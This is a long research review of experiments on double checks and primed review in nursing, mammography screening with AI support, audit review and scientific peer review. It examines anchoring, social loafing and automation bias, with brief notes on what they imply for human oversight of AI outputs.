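Research on double checks has mostly overlooked the distinction between independent and primed checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of which reported whether and how they separated the two. None measured harm to patients. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, an earlier simulation by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), found that pairs of nurses who had to double-check caught the planted errors more often than pairs in the single-check group (seven of 21 pairs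 compared with two of 22), but most still missed errors.

A newer randomized simulation, published in March 2026, tested double checks that really were independent. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to prepare medicines with errors planted among them. Each pair used both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. Double checks caught 77.7% of the errors and single checks caught 66.3%, but the second check added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

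| Nurses | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Only the experienced nurses benefited. The apparent drop among the others could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the improvement that a second opinion should bring.

Shared blind spots alone cannot explain that. Even if two nurses always missed the same errors, a double check would catch as many as a single check, as long as each nurse worked as carefully as she did alone. If the nurses don't always miss the same errors and the second check still adds nothing, at least one of them must be checking less well than she would alone.

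Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share responsibility for the result. The simulation measured it by comparing how many errors a nurse caught as the only checker with how many she caught as the first of two. Early-career nurses caught 26% more when checking alone. Perhaps they relied on the colleague who would check after them, although working in a pair could also have distracted them.

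Blinding does not prevent social loafing, because the first nurse knows that another check is coming even though she has no earlier verdict to copy. Loafing could also occur if a human rater knows that an AI will check her labels, or if an AI developer's safety team knows that outside evaluators will test the model before release. An organisation that adds a second check should therefore measure whether the first one has got worse.

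### When the first opinion comes from an AI

The evidence so far concerns opinions from fellow clinicians, but *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested advice that supposedly came from an AI system. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and saw the supposed AI rating with each image. The first ten AI ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

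| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, though the very experienced group had only five radiologists. Across all 40 images, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. The supposed AI was right on 70%, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying it every time. They repeated most of its mistakes and overruled it on a fifth of the images where it was right.

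These figures do not show how much the wrong ratings reduced accuracy, because they compare different images rather than aided and unaided readings of the same images. Some of the images with wrong ratings may also have been harder to read. A system that gives ten correct answers in a row and then errs on 12 of 40 images is also unusually likely to mislead readers. Thomas Dratsch suggested safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), including showing how confident the system is and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

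*Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, first presented a study that includes the unaided readings the earlier experiment lacked. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, which appeared in full in July 2026. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely when using the tool.

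The AI's false alarms did not have a matching effect. When the AI had wrongly marked healthy women's images, readers correctly cleared 39% of them with its help and 21% without it. The AI gave each mark a score, so a low score may have reassured readers about women they would otherwise have recalled. Readers may also have become more cautious about recalling women by the second round.

The AI misled these readers more when it left an image unmarked than when it marked one, while second readers in the English data followed a colleague's recall and ignored an all-clear. An important difference is that two-thirds of the AI study's 60 test cases were cancers, so an unmarked image was much more informative than it would be in ordinary screening, where about one woman in 100 has cancer. The study included only 14 cancers that the AI missed, so the size of the drop could easily change in a larger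 test.

Other studies have found that AI support helps. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their attention on suspicious areas. The two eye-tracking studies are compatible because AI marks may draw attention towards some areas and away from others. That would help when the AI has marked the cancer and hurt when it hasn't.

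Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, discusses a similar pair of studies from July 2026 and concludes that the human reader is what reconciles them. Simple arithmetic may also reconcile them. Suppose an AI marks 85% of cancers, and readers become 32 percentage points worse at finding the other 15%. That lowers overall sensitivity by 4.8 points, which a gain of just under six points on the marked cancers would offset. An AI that rarely misses cancers can therefore cause a lot of over-reliance and still help patients on balance.

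### What the Swedish trial can and cannot settle

The largest trial of AI in breast screening found a benefit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (sensitivity), and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups (specificity). Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

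These results count against the idea that showing radiologists an AI's output must make screening worse. But they cannot isolate the effect of seeing that output, because the trial changed several things at once. In the trial, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10, roughly the riskiest tenth, went to two radiologists, and all the others went to one. The AI's score therefore determined how many radiologists would read each examination before any of them saw an image.

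Radiologists knew the risk score from the beginning. For scores of 8 or more, they first read the images without the AI's marks and then looked again with them. Showing the score from the beginning made this informed review. Adding the marks later was closer to staged review, though radiologists did not have to record an answer before seeing them. Radiologists in the trial also had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% of women unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. For those women, the instructions may have influenced recall decisions more than the radiologists' response to the score did.

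In the Swedish trial, when two radiologists read the same examination, in either group, the second could see the first one's decision, as is normal practice in the region. The trial therefore compared AI support with double reading that wasn't blinded, and it can't show whether AI support would have done better than two blinded readers. In the Dutch months of blinded reading, hiding the first decision raised sensitivity by about seven percentage points, similar to the gain from AI in Sweden. But the programmes differ too much for a direct comparison, particularly because the Swedish radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

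Another Swedish study used an AI as a separate reader, and the radiologists made their first assessments without seeing its opinion. An AI and one radiologist together did about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie, and replacing a radiologist with the AI reduced false alarms. The AI's judgment can therefore be useful without influencing the first human reading. The study does not show whether radiologists would have done better or worse if they had seen the AI's opinion.

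### A study that would settle it

A decisive study would use random assignment, as the biopsy trial did, but show second readers the first reader's actual decisions. Most of those decisions would be right and most would match the second reader's own view, as in ordinary work. Each reading session would be randomly assigned to be blind, informed or staged, so that the same readers worked under all three arrangements. The Swedish radiologists did something similar when they rolled a die before each session to choose which group's images to read.

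First readers should not know which arrangement will follow, because they might change how carefully they work, as the nurses seem to have done. The researchers would record both readers' decisions, send every disagreement to an arbiter and follow all the women for several years. They could then count the cancers that both readers had missed and those that the arbiters had dismissed, and estimate the results under either rule for disagreements.

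The study would support showing the first judgment if informed readers caught more cancers without missing more of the same ones as their colleagues. It would support hiding the judgment if informed readers were as accurate individually as blind readers but the programme as a whole missed more cancers. It would support staged review if readers using that method matched the blind readers' first answers and then improved on them. Repeating the study with an AI as the first reader would show whether the findings also apply to AI judgments.

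Such a trial would have to be large. The Dutch figures suggest that, under arbitration, blinding increases sensitivity by about 3.3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about 2,700 cancers. At the rate in the English data, that means about 260,000 women per group, or 780,000 for all three arrangements. English centres screened more women than that in the two years that Cooper and colleagues studied, and their software can already hide the first decision.

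## How auditors review work whose conclusion is already written

An audit manager can't review a junior colleague's file without knowing its conclusion, because part of the job is to decide whether the evidence in the file supports that conclusion. A radiologist, by contrast, can read a mammogram without knowing what a colleague thought of it. Outside reviewers of an AI developer's safety argument face the same difficulty as the audit manager. Auditors have long worked this way, and researchers have run experiments on how well they do it.

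### From the client's books to the partner's signature

The client makes the first judgment in an audit. The company's managers draw up the accounts, and every figure in them is a claim, for example that gross profit was $20 million. An auditor known as the preparer tests the figure and records the tests, evidence and conclusion in the working papers. An audit manager reads and comments on those papers, and may ask the preparer for more work. A partner then reviews the main judgments and signs the firm's opinion. By then, three auditors may have accepted a figure that none of them estimated independently.

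Reviewing work is different from repeating it. An auditor who repeats the work goes back to the invoices and reaches her own figure, which she can do without seeing the preparer's. A reviewer reads what the preparer did and asks whether it was the right work and whether it justifies the conclusion. The two methods catch different mistakes. If the preparer misread an invoice, repeating the test would probably reveal it, but a reviewer who sees only the misread amount would not notice. If the preparer tested invoices from January to November and the client inflated its December sales, repeating the test would give the same reassuring result, but a reviewer could notice that December was missing.

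Auditors can also get an independent figure without repeating the work. In an analytical procedure, the auditor predicts a balance from past accounts and business conditions, then compares the prediction with the client's figure. A small difference supports the client's figure, and the auditor investigates a large one. This works only if the client's figure didn't influence the prediction. In *Substantive Analytical Procedures* (2024), the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, proposed barring auditors from basing their prediction on the client's own figure, a practice it calls "circular auditing".

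In practice, auditors usually have the client's figures in front of them when they make the prediction.

### Predicting a figure after seeing it

In *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?*, Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) tested how much this matters with 59 senior auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors had about four years' experience on average and worked on a case drawn from a real audit. A manufacturer had reported gross profit of $20.0 million, up 15% on the year before, but the figure was $1 million too high because management had not properly adjusted its standard costs (the costs it assumes in advance) to match what it had spent.

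All 59 auditors received three years of audited accounts and predicted this year's gross profit. A random 31 also received this year's unaudited figures before predicting, while the other 28 received them afterwards. They all then learned that their manager considered the rise significant and wanted them to investigate it.

The auditors had five possible explanations for the rise. Two were innocent: cheaper raw materials and a shift towards more profitable products. The other three were accounting errors, one of which was the actual cause. The auditors rated each explanation, read the results of an audit test of each, and chose the one they thought best explained the rise.

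| | Saw the client's figures before predicting | Saw them after predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction of gross profit | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Likelihood of the innocent explanations (1 to 10) | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Likelihood of the errors (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Ranked the test of the true cause as most relevant | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Chose the true cause | 4 of 31 (13%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
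| Final view of the client's figure (10 is "reasonably stated") | 6.2 | 5.1 |

The gap in finding the true cause is 41 percentage points, but the groups are so small that the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60. Some auditors in each group blamed the wrong error, though an auditor who does that will at least keep asking questions. Including these auditors, about 85% of those who predicted first suspected some error, compared with 35% of the others.

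Auditors who made their predictions before seeing the client's figures were no more accurate than those who had seen them. The correct gross profit was about $19.0 million. The first group's average prediction was $0.9 million too low, and the second group's was $0.7 million too high. The unaided predictions were useful because they were independent of the figures they were meant to test.

In one respect the experiment probably understates the problem. The predictions of the auditors who had seen the client's figures differed from the reported profit by $0.78 million on average, less than the $1 million error that counted as material in this case. In a real audit, many of them might have seen no reason to investigate, but in the experiment they had to because the manager asked them to.

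### Why the search goes wrong

Pike and colleagues explain the result with the selective accessibility model, a theory of anchoring. When an auditor sees a profit of $20 million, she first recalls things that would make that figure plausible, such as a good year for sales. Those thoughts remain easy to recall, so they affect which explanations she takes seriously and which evidence seems relevant. An auditor who hasn't seen the figure draws on a wider range of what she knows.

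The later steps of the experiment fit this account. Among the auditors who ranked the right test as most relevant, 14 of the 16 who had predicted first later named the true cause, but only two of the six who had seen the client's figures did. Six people is a very small sample, but having the right evidence does not seem to have been enough. Pike and colleagues also found that seeing the figures early had no significant direct effect on the final assessment after they controlled for how each auditor had weighed the true cause and its evidence.

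A desire for consistency might produce the same pattern. Auditors who had already written down a prediction close to the client's figure would have had to admit that their own number was wrong too if they rejected the client's. Either way, giving auditors a balanced checklist afterwards seems to be a weak remedy, since both groups received the same five explanations and test results.

The case left out much of a real audit. The auditors had no time limit, didn't know the client and didn't have to think of the explanations themselves. Pike and colleagues suspect that auditors who had seen the figures would have come up with mostly innocent explanations on their own. They also accept that a later reviewer might have caught the mistake.

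### When the partner's view comes first

Audit firms have moved towards reviewing work while it is in progress, so preparers learn their superiors' views earlier than they used to. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, tested how this affects going-concern judgments, in which auditors assess whether a company can stay in business. Some auditors learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and others learned it afterwards.

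The auditors who learned the partner's view early rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with it than those who learned it later, and their conclusions were closer to it. Everyone knew the partner's view before giving a conclusion, so a last-minute wish to please the partner can't explain the difference. Learning the view early seems to have changed how the auditors read the evidence.

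Wilks then found that auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not anticipate that learning the supervisor's view earlier would increase that agreement. A partner who knows that juniors tend to defer may therefore still think it harmless to share her opinion at the start. She could easily wait until the preparer has recorded a conclusion, as in staged review.

Even if the partner kept quiet, auditors' own leanings could still distort how they read the evidence. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports that both groups distorted new information to support whichever option they already leaned towards, although auditors did so less than salespeople. Making them accountable for their decisions, much as a supervisor's review would, reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not at all among auditors. Perhaps auditors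 are so used to being reviewed that added accountability makes no difference to them.

### Reviewers who know the preparer is biased

Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman ran an experiment on audit reviewers, described in Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases*. In it, 119 managers and senior managers from two of the largest accounting firms, with an average of more than nine years' experience, reviewed a preparer's judgment about a manufacturer. The manufacturer's stock might have lost value because a competitor had developed a cheaper and possibly better product.

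Half the reviewers saw a preparer's conclusion that the company need not reduce the recorded value of its stock. The other half saw a recommendation to write it down by $1.2 million. Some reviewers in each half also learned how the preparer felt about the client's financial controller, whom the preparer had dealt with at another company. The preparer who wanted no write-down liked him, and the one who wanted the $1.2 million write-down found him arrogant and unpleasant. The reviewers then gave their own figures.

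| Preparer's conclusion | Average write-down, feelings not mentioned | Average write-down, feelings mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| Write-down of $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 |

Among reviewers who did not know the preparer's feelings, changing the conclusion from zero to $1.2 million raised the average write-down by about $64,000, or 5% of the difference between the two conclusions. That increase was not statistically significant. Among reviewers who did know, the same change raised the average by about $315,000, or 26%.

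The 5% figure is encouraging for ordinary review, because experienced managers who read a colleague's conclusion alongside the evidence still largely made up their own minds. But each group had only about 30 people. Every manager also saw a preparer's conclusion, so the experiment can't show what they would have decided without one.

The 26% is harder to explain, since a reviewer who hears that a preparer dislikes the controller ought to trust the preparer less. Reviewers probably knew of the risk, because 38 of 40 experienced auditors in a supplementary test accepted that such feelings might distort a preparer's judgment. Frank and Hoffman suggest an "ironic rebound," in which someone trying to disregard a judgment keeps it in mind by checking that she isn't relying on it. According to the American Accounting Association, nobody had previously tested whether professionals such as auditors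 are prone to this. Reviewers may also have picked up some of the preparer's liking or dislike for the controller.

Hoffman advises reviewers to ask what the preparer would probably have concluded from the evidence in the working papers alone. Reviewers may find working this out easier than trying not to think about a number.

### Last year's opinion

Auditors also see conclusions from earlier years. In *Is auditor financial decision-making affected by prior audit report information?*, Muñoz-Izquierdo, Camacho-Miñano and colleagues (2024) asked 175 auditors with less than a year's experience to choose an audit opinion for a fictional manufacturer. Some saw accounts showing severe financial trouble, and others saw an ambiguous case with milder difficulties. The previous year's opinion was clean, clean with a warning paragraph, negative because of doubts about the company's survival, or missing.

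In the ambiguous case, 37% of those who saw no earlier opinion gave a negative one, compared with 28% of those who saw a clean opinion and 71% of those who saw a negative one. When the company was clearly in trouble, the figures were 64%, 50% and 75%, and the difference between the clean and negative conditions could be due to chance. Each of these groups had 19 to 25 people.

Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues' argument that last year's opinion should be irrelevant seems too strict, because a company whose survival a competent auditor doubted a year ago is more likely to be in danger now. It also makes sense that a negative opinion moved people further than a clean one, because most companies get clean opinions. Similarly, the English mammogram readers followed a colleague's recalls but not her all-clears. The experiment doesn't show how much of the jump from 37% to 71% was justified.

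In a further experiment with 83 auditors, the earlier opinion had less influence on those with more experience. But the auditors were divided among 24 combinations of accounts, earlier opinion and experience, with only three or four people in each. The task was also much less work than a real audit. Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues grouped participants in the main experiment by their decisions in several ways, and every group spent less than 50 seconds on the balance sheet on average.

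### What an open file makes possible

Most of these experiments measure the harm of seeing a conclusion but not the benefits of review. If a second auditor works without seeing the first conclusion and arrives at $18 million instead of $20 million, the firm knows that something may be wrong but not what. A reviewer with the working papers can find the out-of-date costs. Pike and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which 82% of managers' review comments called for additional or follow-up work. The managers evidently did more than sign off, though the figure doesn't show how many real errors they found.

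ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms* describes an informal test of chatbots on audit work in which visible reasoning revealed a mistake. When the testers asked for a percentage that should depend on the client's risk, Claude chose 75%, the figure for a low-risk client, and cited the client's long relationship with its auditor. A long relationship does not make a client low-risk, and Claude had overlooked a new finance director and high turnover among the finance staff. Without Claude's explanation, 75% might have looked reasonable.

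Defenders of review also say, plausibly, that preparers work harder when they know someone will question them, but more effort doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Pike and colleagues list accountability among the factors known to affect whether auditors find the cause of an unexpected change. They also cite research in which neither accountability nor experience overcame the effect of irrelevant knowledge. The auditors who distorted evidence towards their preference did so just as much when they had to answer for their decisions.

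### Changing the task instead of warning the reviewer

Changing the order or structure of the work has a better record. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers of US-listed companies assess their own internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Because managers do this first, an auditor assessing the same controls may already know their conclusion. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008) tested a remedy in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*. Pike and colleagues describe it as restructuring the task to direct attention away from irrelevant information and towards relevant evidence. They report that it reduced the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of setting aside something one already knows, and suggest building a similar aid for analytical procedures.

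Much of the recent advice on AI in auditing relies instead on reviewers being aware of automation bias. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK regulator, warns that the bias can lead people to make poor decisions when an AI system pauses for their approval. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) summarises the guidance as asking reviewers to be competent and sceptical, know the tool's main risks and stay alert to automation bias. AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors*, from the Australian standard-setter, recommends training staff to avoid automation bias.

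There is limited evidence that knowing about anchoring protects auditors from it. Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021), in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, found that auditors who knew about anchoring were less prone to it, but they studied only 85 Swiss auditors on simplified tasks. Auditors who already know about anchoring may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Pike and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which instructions alone did not remove the bias. Frank and Hoffman's result suggests that a warning about a particular source can even increase that source's influence, though their experiment did not involve reviewing an AI's work.

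The FRC's advice on designing AI systems may be more useful. It recommends splitting complex work into steps with review points between them, so that people catch errors before they spread. For example, an auditor could check which contract clauses an AI tool has picked out before the tool determines whether the contract contains a lease. The tool's conclusion can't anchor her then, because the tool hasn't reached one. This is as close to blind review as an auditor can get while still seeing the work, although the AI has selected which clauses she looks at.

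The FRC also says that human review may be less extensive when a tool has consistently performed well in testing and staff know how to use it. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but a firm that reviews less will also find fewer errors, and it could easily mistake the drop for proof that the tool is reliable.

International auditing standards still lag behind firms' use of AI. *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026), from the IAASB, which writes the standards, lists supervising and reviewing AI-assisted work among firms' practical difficulties. The IAASB published the first of its four guides on AI tools in November 2026, according to ISCA's *International News* (2026). Its guide on using and overseeing the tools in individual audits is not due until April or May 2027, according to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*.

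*AI* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that the share of EY's inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. Inspection results like these can't show how much of the improvement came from better preparation and how much from better review.

### Where nobody can hide the conclusion

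An audit firm that can't hide a conclusion from a reviewer can still control when she sees it. Before opening the file, the reviewer could use past accounts and industry data to predict the main figures, and write her predictions down. She could then read the evidence before the preparer's conclusion. This wouldn't always be possible, because a manager who has worked with a client all year already knows roughly what it will report. Pike and colleagues doubt that firms could simply require auditors to make predictions before seeing any current figures. A colleague from another team could make the predictions instead.

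The firm could also pay someone to repeat the work on a small random sample of files, using the source documents but not the working papers. This would show how often review misses errors that never appear in the file, such as the misread invoice.

An experiment on these arrangements would need audit managers, realistic files and planted errors. Some errors should be visible in the working papers, such as a missing month, and others only in the source documents. Most files should contain no serious error, so that researchers can also count false alarms. Researchers would randomly assign managers to read the conclusion first, read the evidence first, or make their own prediction before opening the file. Telling half of each group that an AI had prepared the file would show whether managers treat an AI's conclusions differently from a colleague's.

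Such a study could be far smaller than a screening trial because the researchers would know where the errors were. If the true benefit of predicting first were half as large as in Pike and colleagues' experiment, with 33% of managers finding an error instead of 13%, about 65 managers per arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Comparing the effect between human and AI preparers would take more managers. The researchers should also record the hours each manager spends, since a firm could instead use those hours to repeat more of the work.

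## What peer reviewers do when they see other scores

Reviewers of scientific papers and grant proposals usually form a view before they read anyone else's, whereas audit managers seldom form one before they read the preparer's conclusion. Peer reviewers score the work alone, then read one another's opinions and may change their scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers at the journal *Science* can do this before their reports go to the editor. Peer review is thus a large-scale form of staged review, and several randomized experiments have used it to test what happens to a reviewer's independent judgment once the reviewer sees that others disagree.

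### Scores from reviewers who did not exist

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran an experiment during a competition for short proposals on medical problems that computing might help solve. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Most then saw a range, such as "2–5", that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these ranges, setting each one entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. The prizes depended only on the original scores, so the deception cost no applicant any money.

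Reviewers who saw invented scores revised their own in 47% of cases. All but one of the revisions moved towards the invented scores, usually by one point. In a control group, reviewers saw only their own scores again and could change them, but none of the 30 reviews changed, so a second look alone was not enough to make people reconsider.

These revisions don't necessarily show conformity. Suppose a reviewer gave a proposal 6 and then saw "2–5". If two equally reliable colleagues had given it 2 and 5, the best combined estimate would be the average of the three scores, 4.3. A reviewer who believed the scores were real should therefore have dropped by more than a point. Those who dropped by one gave the other scores too little weight, if anything, as people usually do in advice-taking experiments. But because the scores they saw were invented, the revisions could improve accuracy only by luck.

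The reviewers' indifference to the type of expertise behind the scores is stronger evidence that they weren't learning from them. Teplitskiy and colleagues described the invented reviewers either as life scientists in a similar field or as data scientists. People trained in the same discipline tend to make the same mistakes, so someone trying to learn should give more weight to disagreement from an equally competent outsider. Yet reviewers revised 48% of the time when the scores supposedly came from their own discipline and 46% when they came from the other.

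That looks like a response to being outnumbered, but there are other explanations. The proposals combined medicine and computing, so both kinds of expert were relevant. Reviewers may also have ignored the description, or trusted experts in their own field more but also valued an outside view. If overseers of AI are also indifferent to the source of a verdict, a poor monitor could sway them about as much as a good one.

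Reviewers' own status made more difference. Women were about 13 percentage points more likely to revise than men, and the gap was wider in fields with few women. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers were 24 points less likely to revise than the rest. Neither difference seems to reflect skill, because original scores were about equally close to the average of the other real reviewers' scores whether the reviewer was a man or a woman, more cited or less. Letting people revise therefore gave extra weight to men and highly cited reviewers, whose original scores were no better by this measure. Teplitskiy and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft, *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, that they couldn't tell which group revised too much or too little.

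### Reasons that follow the score

Lane and colleagues combined this experiment with a second one, in which 92 reviewers assessed 50 proposals for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. This time the awards were up to $50,000 each. Across both experiments, reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, compared with reviewers who saw similar scores.

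Lane and colleagues conclude that seeing lower scores influences reviewers more than seeing higher ones, which would favour safe proposals over bold ones. The evidence for this is weaker than those averages suggest. Reviewers who gave very high scores had little chance of seeing higher ones, and those who gave very low scores had little chance of seeing lower ones. Among reviewers with middling scores, who could see either, the changes were almost the same, at 0.63 and 0.56 points. The gap widens again in analyses that compare the same reviewer's responses to different proposals, so the asymmetry may still be real.

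In the second experiment, the researchers also asked reviewers to explain their decisions. The explanations dealt with the proposal's merits in 85% of cases when reviewers saw lower scores, 74% when they saw higher scores and 62% when they saw similar ones. One reviewer who had given a proposal 5 lowered the score to 3 after seeing "1–3", explaining that the applicants hadn't said how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria.

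That flaw may well have been real, but the reviewer went looking for it because of an invented number, and might have looked for strengths if the number had been different. This weakens one of the safeguards for staged review. A written reason such as "the applicants ignored a confounding factor" is evidence that the overseer reconsidered the case on its merits, but the displayed verdict can still determine which merits the overseer considers. An organisation that relies on written reasons could ask overseers for the best argument on each side.

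Lane and colleagues looked separately at the 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to contain the real average of the other reviewers' scores. The revised scores would have replaced four of the ten winners in the first competition and two of the five in the second. Reviewers also agreed more after revising. The experiments did not follow the projects, so nobody knows whether the new winners would have done better research.

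### Learning from a benchmark or matching it

In *Physicians' Responses to Other Physicians' Online Drug Reviews*, Ibuka and Nakajima (2026) tried to separate learning from conformity. Physicians in an online community rated drugs and wrote comments about them. A randomly chosen group saw reference evaluations from other physicians, and the rest did not.

Suppose a physician would have given a drug 4 points but sees a benchmark of 8. If she treats the benchmark as evidence, she should move part of the way towards it, perhaps to 6, and less if she has prescribed the drug often. If she simply wants to match it, she'll give the drug 8. Across a group of physicians who treat the benchmark as evidence, the average distance from it should shrink in proportion to the average movement towards it.

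The ratings failed that test because the distance shrank by substantially more. Many physicians matched the benchmark exactly, and few went past it. Prescribing experience and randomly assigned labels describing the source each made only a small difference. A physician who copies a benchmark may have good reason to trust it, but it is hard to see why experienced and inexperienced physicians would have nearly equal reason.

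The changes in the written comments looked more like learning. Physicians who saw the reference evaluations wrote comments somewhat closer in meaning to those evaluations, especially if they had little experience or had started with a very different view. Their comments did not share more words with the evaluations, so the physicians were probably not just copying. Ibuka and Nakajima suggest that changing a rating takes little effort, while writing a comment takes more and makes people more selective. Asking an overseer for a written assessment as well as a label may therefore preserve more of her own opinion, though Lane and colleagues' reviewers show that written reasons can also be influenced.

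### Does it matter who speaks first?

At large computer science conferences, reviewers submit their reviews, read the authors' replies and one another's reviews, and then discuss the paper online. If the others follow the first speaker, as in an information cascade, whether a paper is accepted could depend on who opens the discussion. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*.

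They chose 1,544 papers that were near the borderline for acceptance and whose reviewers disagreed. For 755 papers picked at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Inviting both reviewers kept the set of participants similar, so that only the order changed. Many reviewers ignored the request, but the most positive reviewer still opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second.

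The conference accepted 21% of papers in the group with positive openers and 25% in the group with negative openers. Herding would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Any herding of this kind was small, because the upper end of the confidence interval is an increase in acceptance of about one percentage point from a positive opener, or roughly two after allowing for the reviewers who ignored the request.

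Some earlier studies found that a group's first proposal predicted its decision well, but people in those studies chose whether to speak first. An assertive person may both speak first and win the argument, even if the speaking order has no effect. Randomly assigning who speaks first avoids this problem.

But the trial can't show whether seeing other opinions changes reviewers' minds, because in both groups all the reviewers could read all the reviews before the discussion began. The first speaker therefore had little left to reveal. Scores moved closer together in both groups, and their standard deviation fell by about a fifth. Reviewers influenced one another, but the order of speaking didn't affect the outcome.

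### Closer together but no closer to the truth

Suppose three reviewers give a paper 3, 5 and 7. They read one another's reviews, and each moves halfway towards the average, so the scores become 4, 5 and 6. The spread has halved, but the average is still 5, so an editor who goes by the average gains nothing. If the paper deserves a 5, the first and third reviewers' scores are now more accurate. If it deserves an 8, the panel is as wrong as before but looks more certain.

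An older study of hospital care, which Stelmakh and colleagues cite, shows how misleading such agreement can be. Thirteen physicians reviewed the records of 95 patients who had suffered serious problems in hospital, such as kidney failure. They judged whether medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been, then discussed each record in pairs and rated it again. The study measured reliability on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect consistency).

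| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Did care cause the problem? Physicians in the same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Did care cause the problem? Physicians in different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, physicians in the same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, physicians in different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion barely brought physicians from different pairs closer together, even though they were all judging the same records. If it had brought out the right answers, agreement across pairs should have risen too. Instead, each pair mostly settled on its own answer. A hospital that measured agreement only within pairs would have thought that discussion made its reviews far more reliable.

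Physicians in the same pair also agreed more than those in different pairs *before* they discussed a record, probably because they had learned each other's habits on earlier cases. An overseer in staged review could pick up an AI rater's habits in the same way. Comparing her first answers with a newcomer's would help reveal this.

### Do reviewers cling to their first scores?

Authors often complain that reviewers ignore good replies to their criticisms. At one major conference in 2016, reviewers changed their scores in only about 10% of reviews after the authors responded. Either anchoring or weak replies could explain this. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial designed to tell these explanations apart.

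The researchers needed a correction that undeniably improved a paper and gave reviewers no reason to penalise the authors for their original mistake. So they wrote a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated chart. The 108 participants, mostly doctoral students in computer science, thought they were helping to study new media in research papers. Half saw the working animation, and the other half saw only its first frame, which showed almost no improvement over the existing method. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and let them revise their scores.

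If the second group had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the people who saw the working chart from the start.

| Average score | Frozen chart | Same people after the correction | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Strength of the evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores for strength of evidence, the rating the chart affected most directly, closed the gap completely. The revised overall scores closed about three-quarters of their gap, and the remainder was well within what chance could produce.

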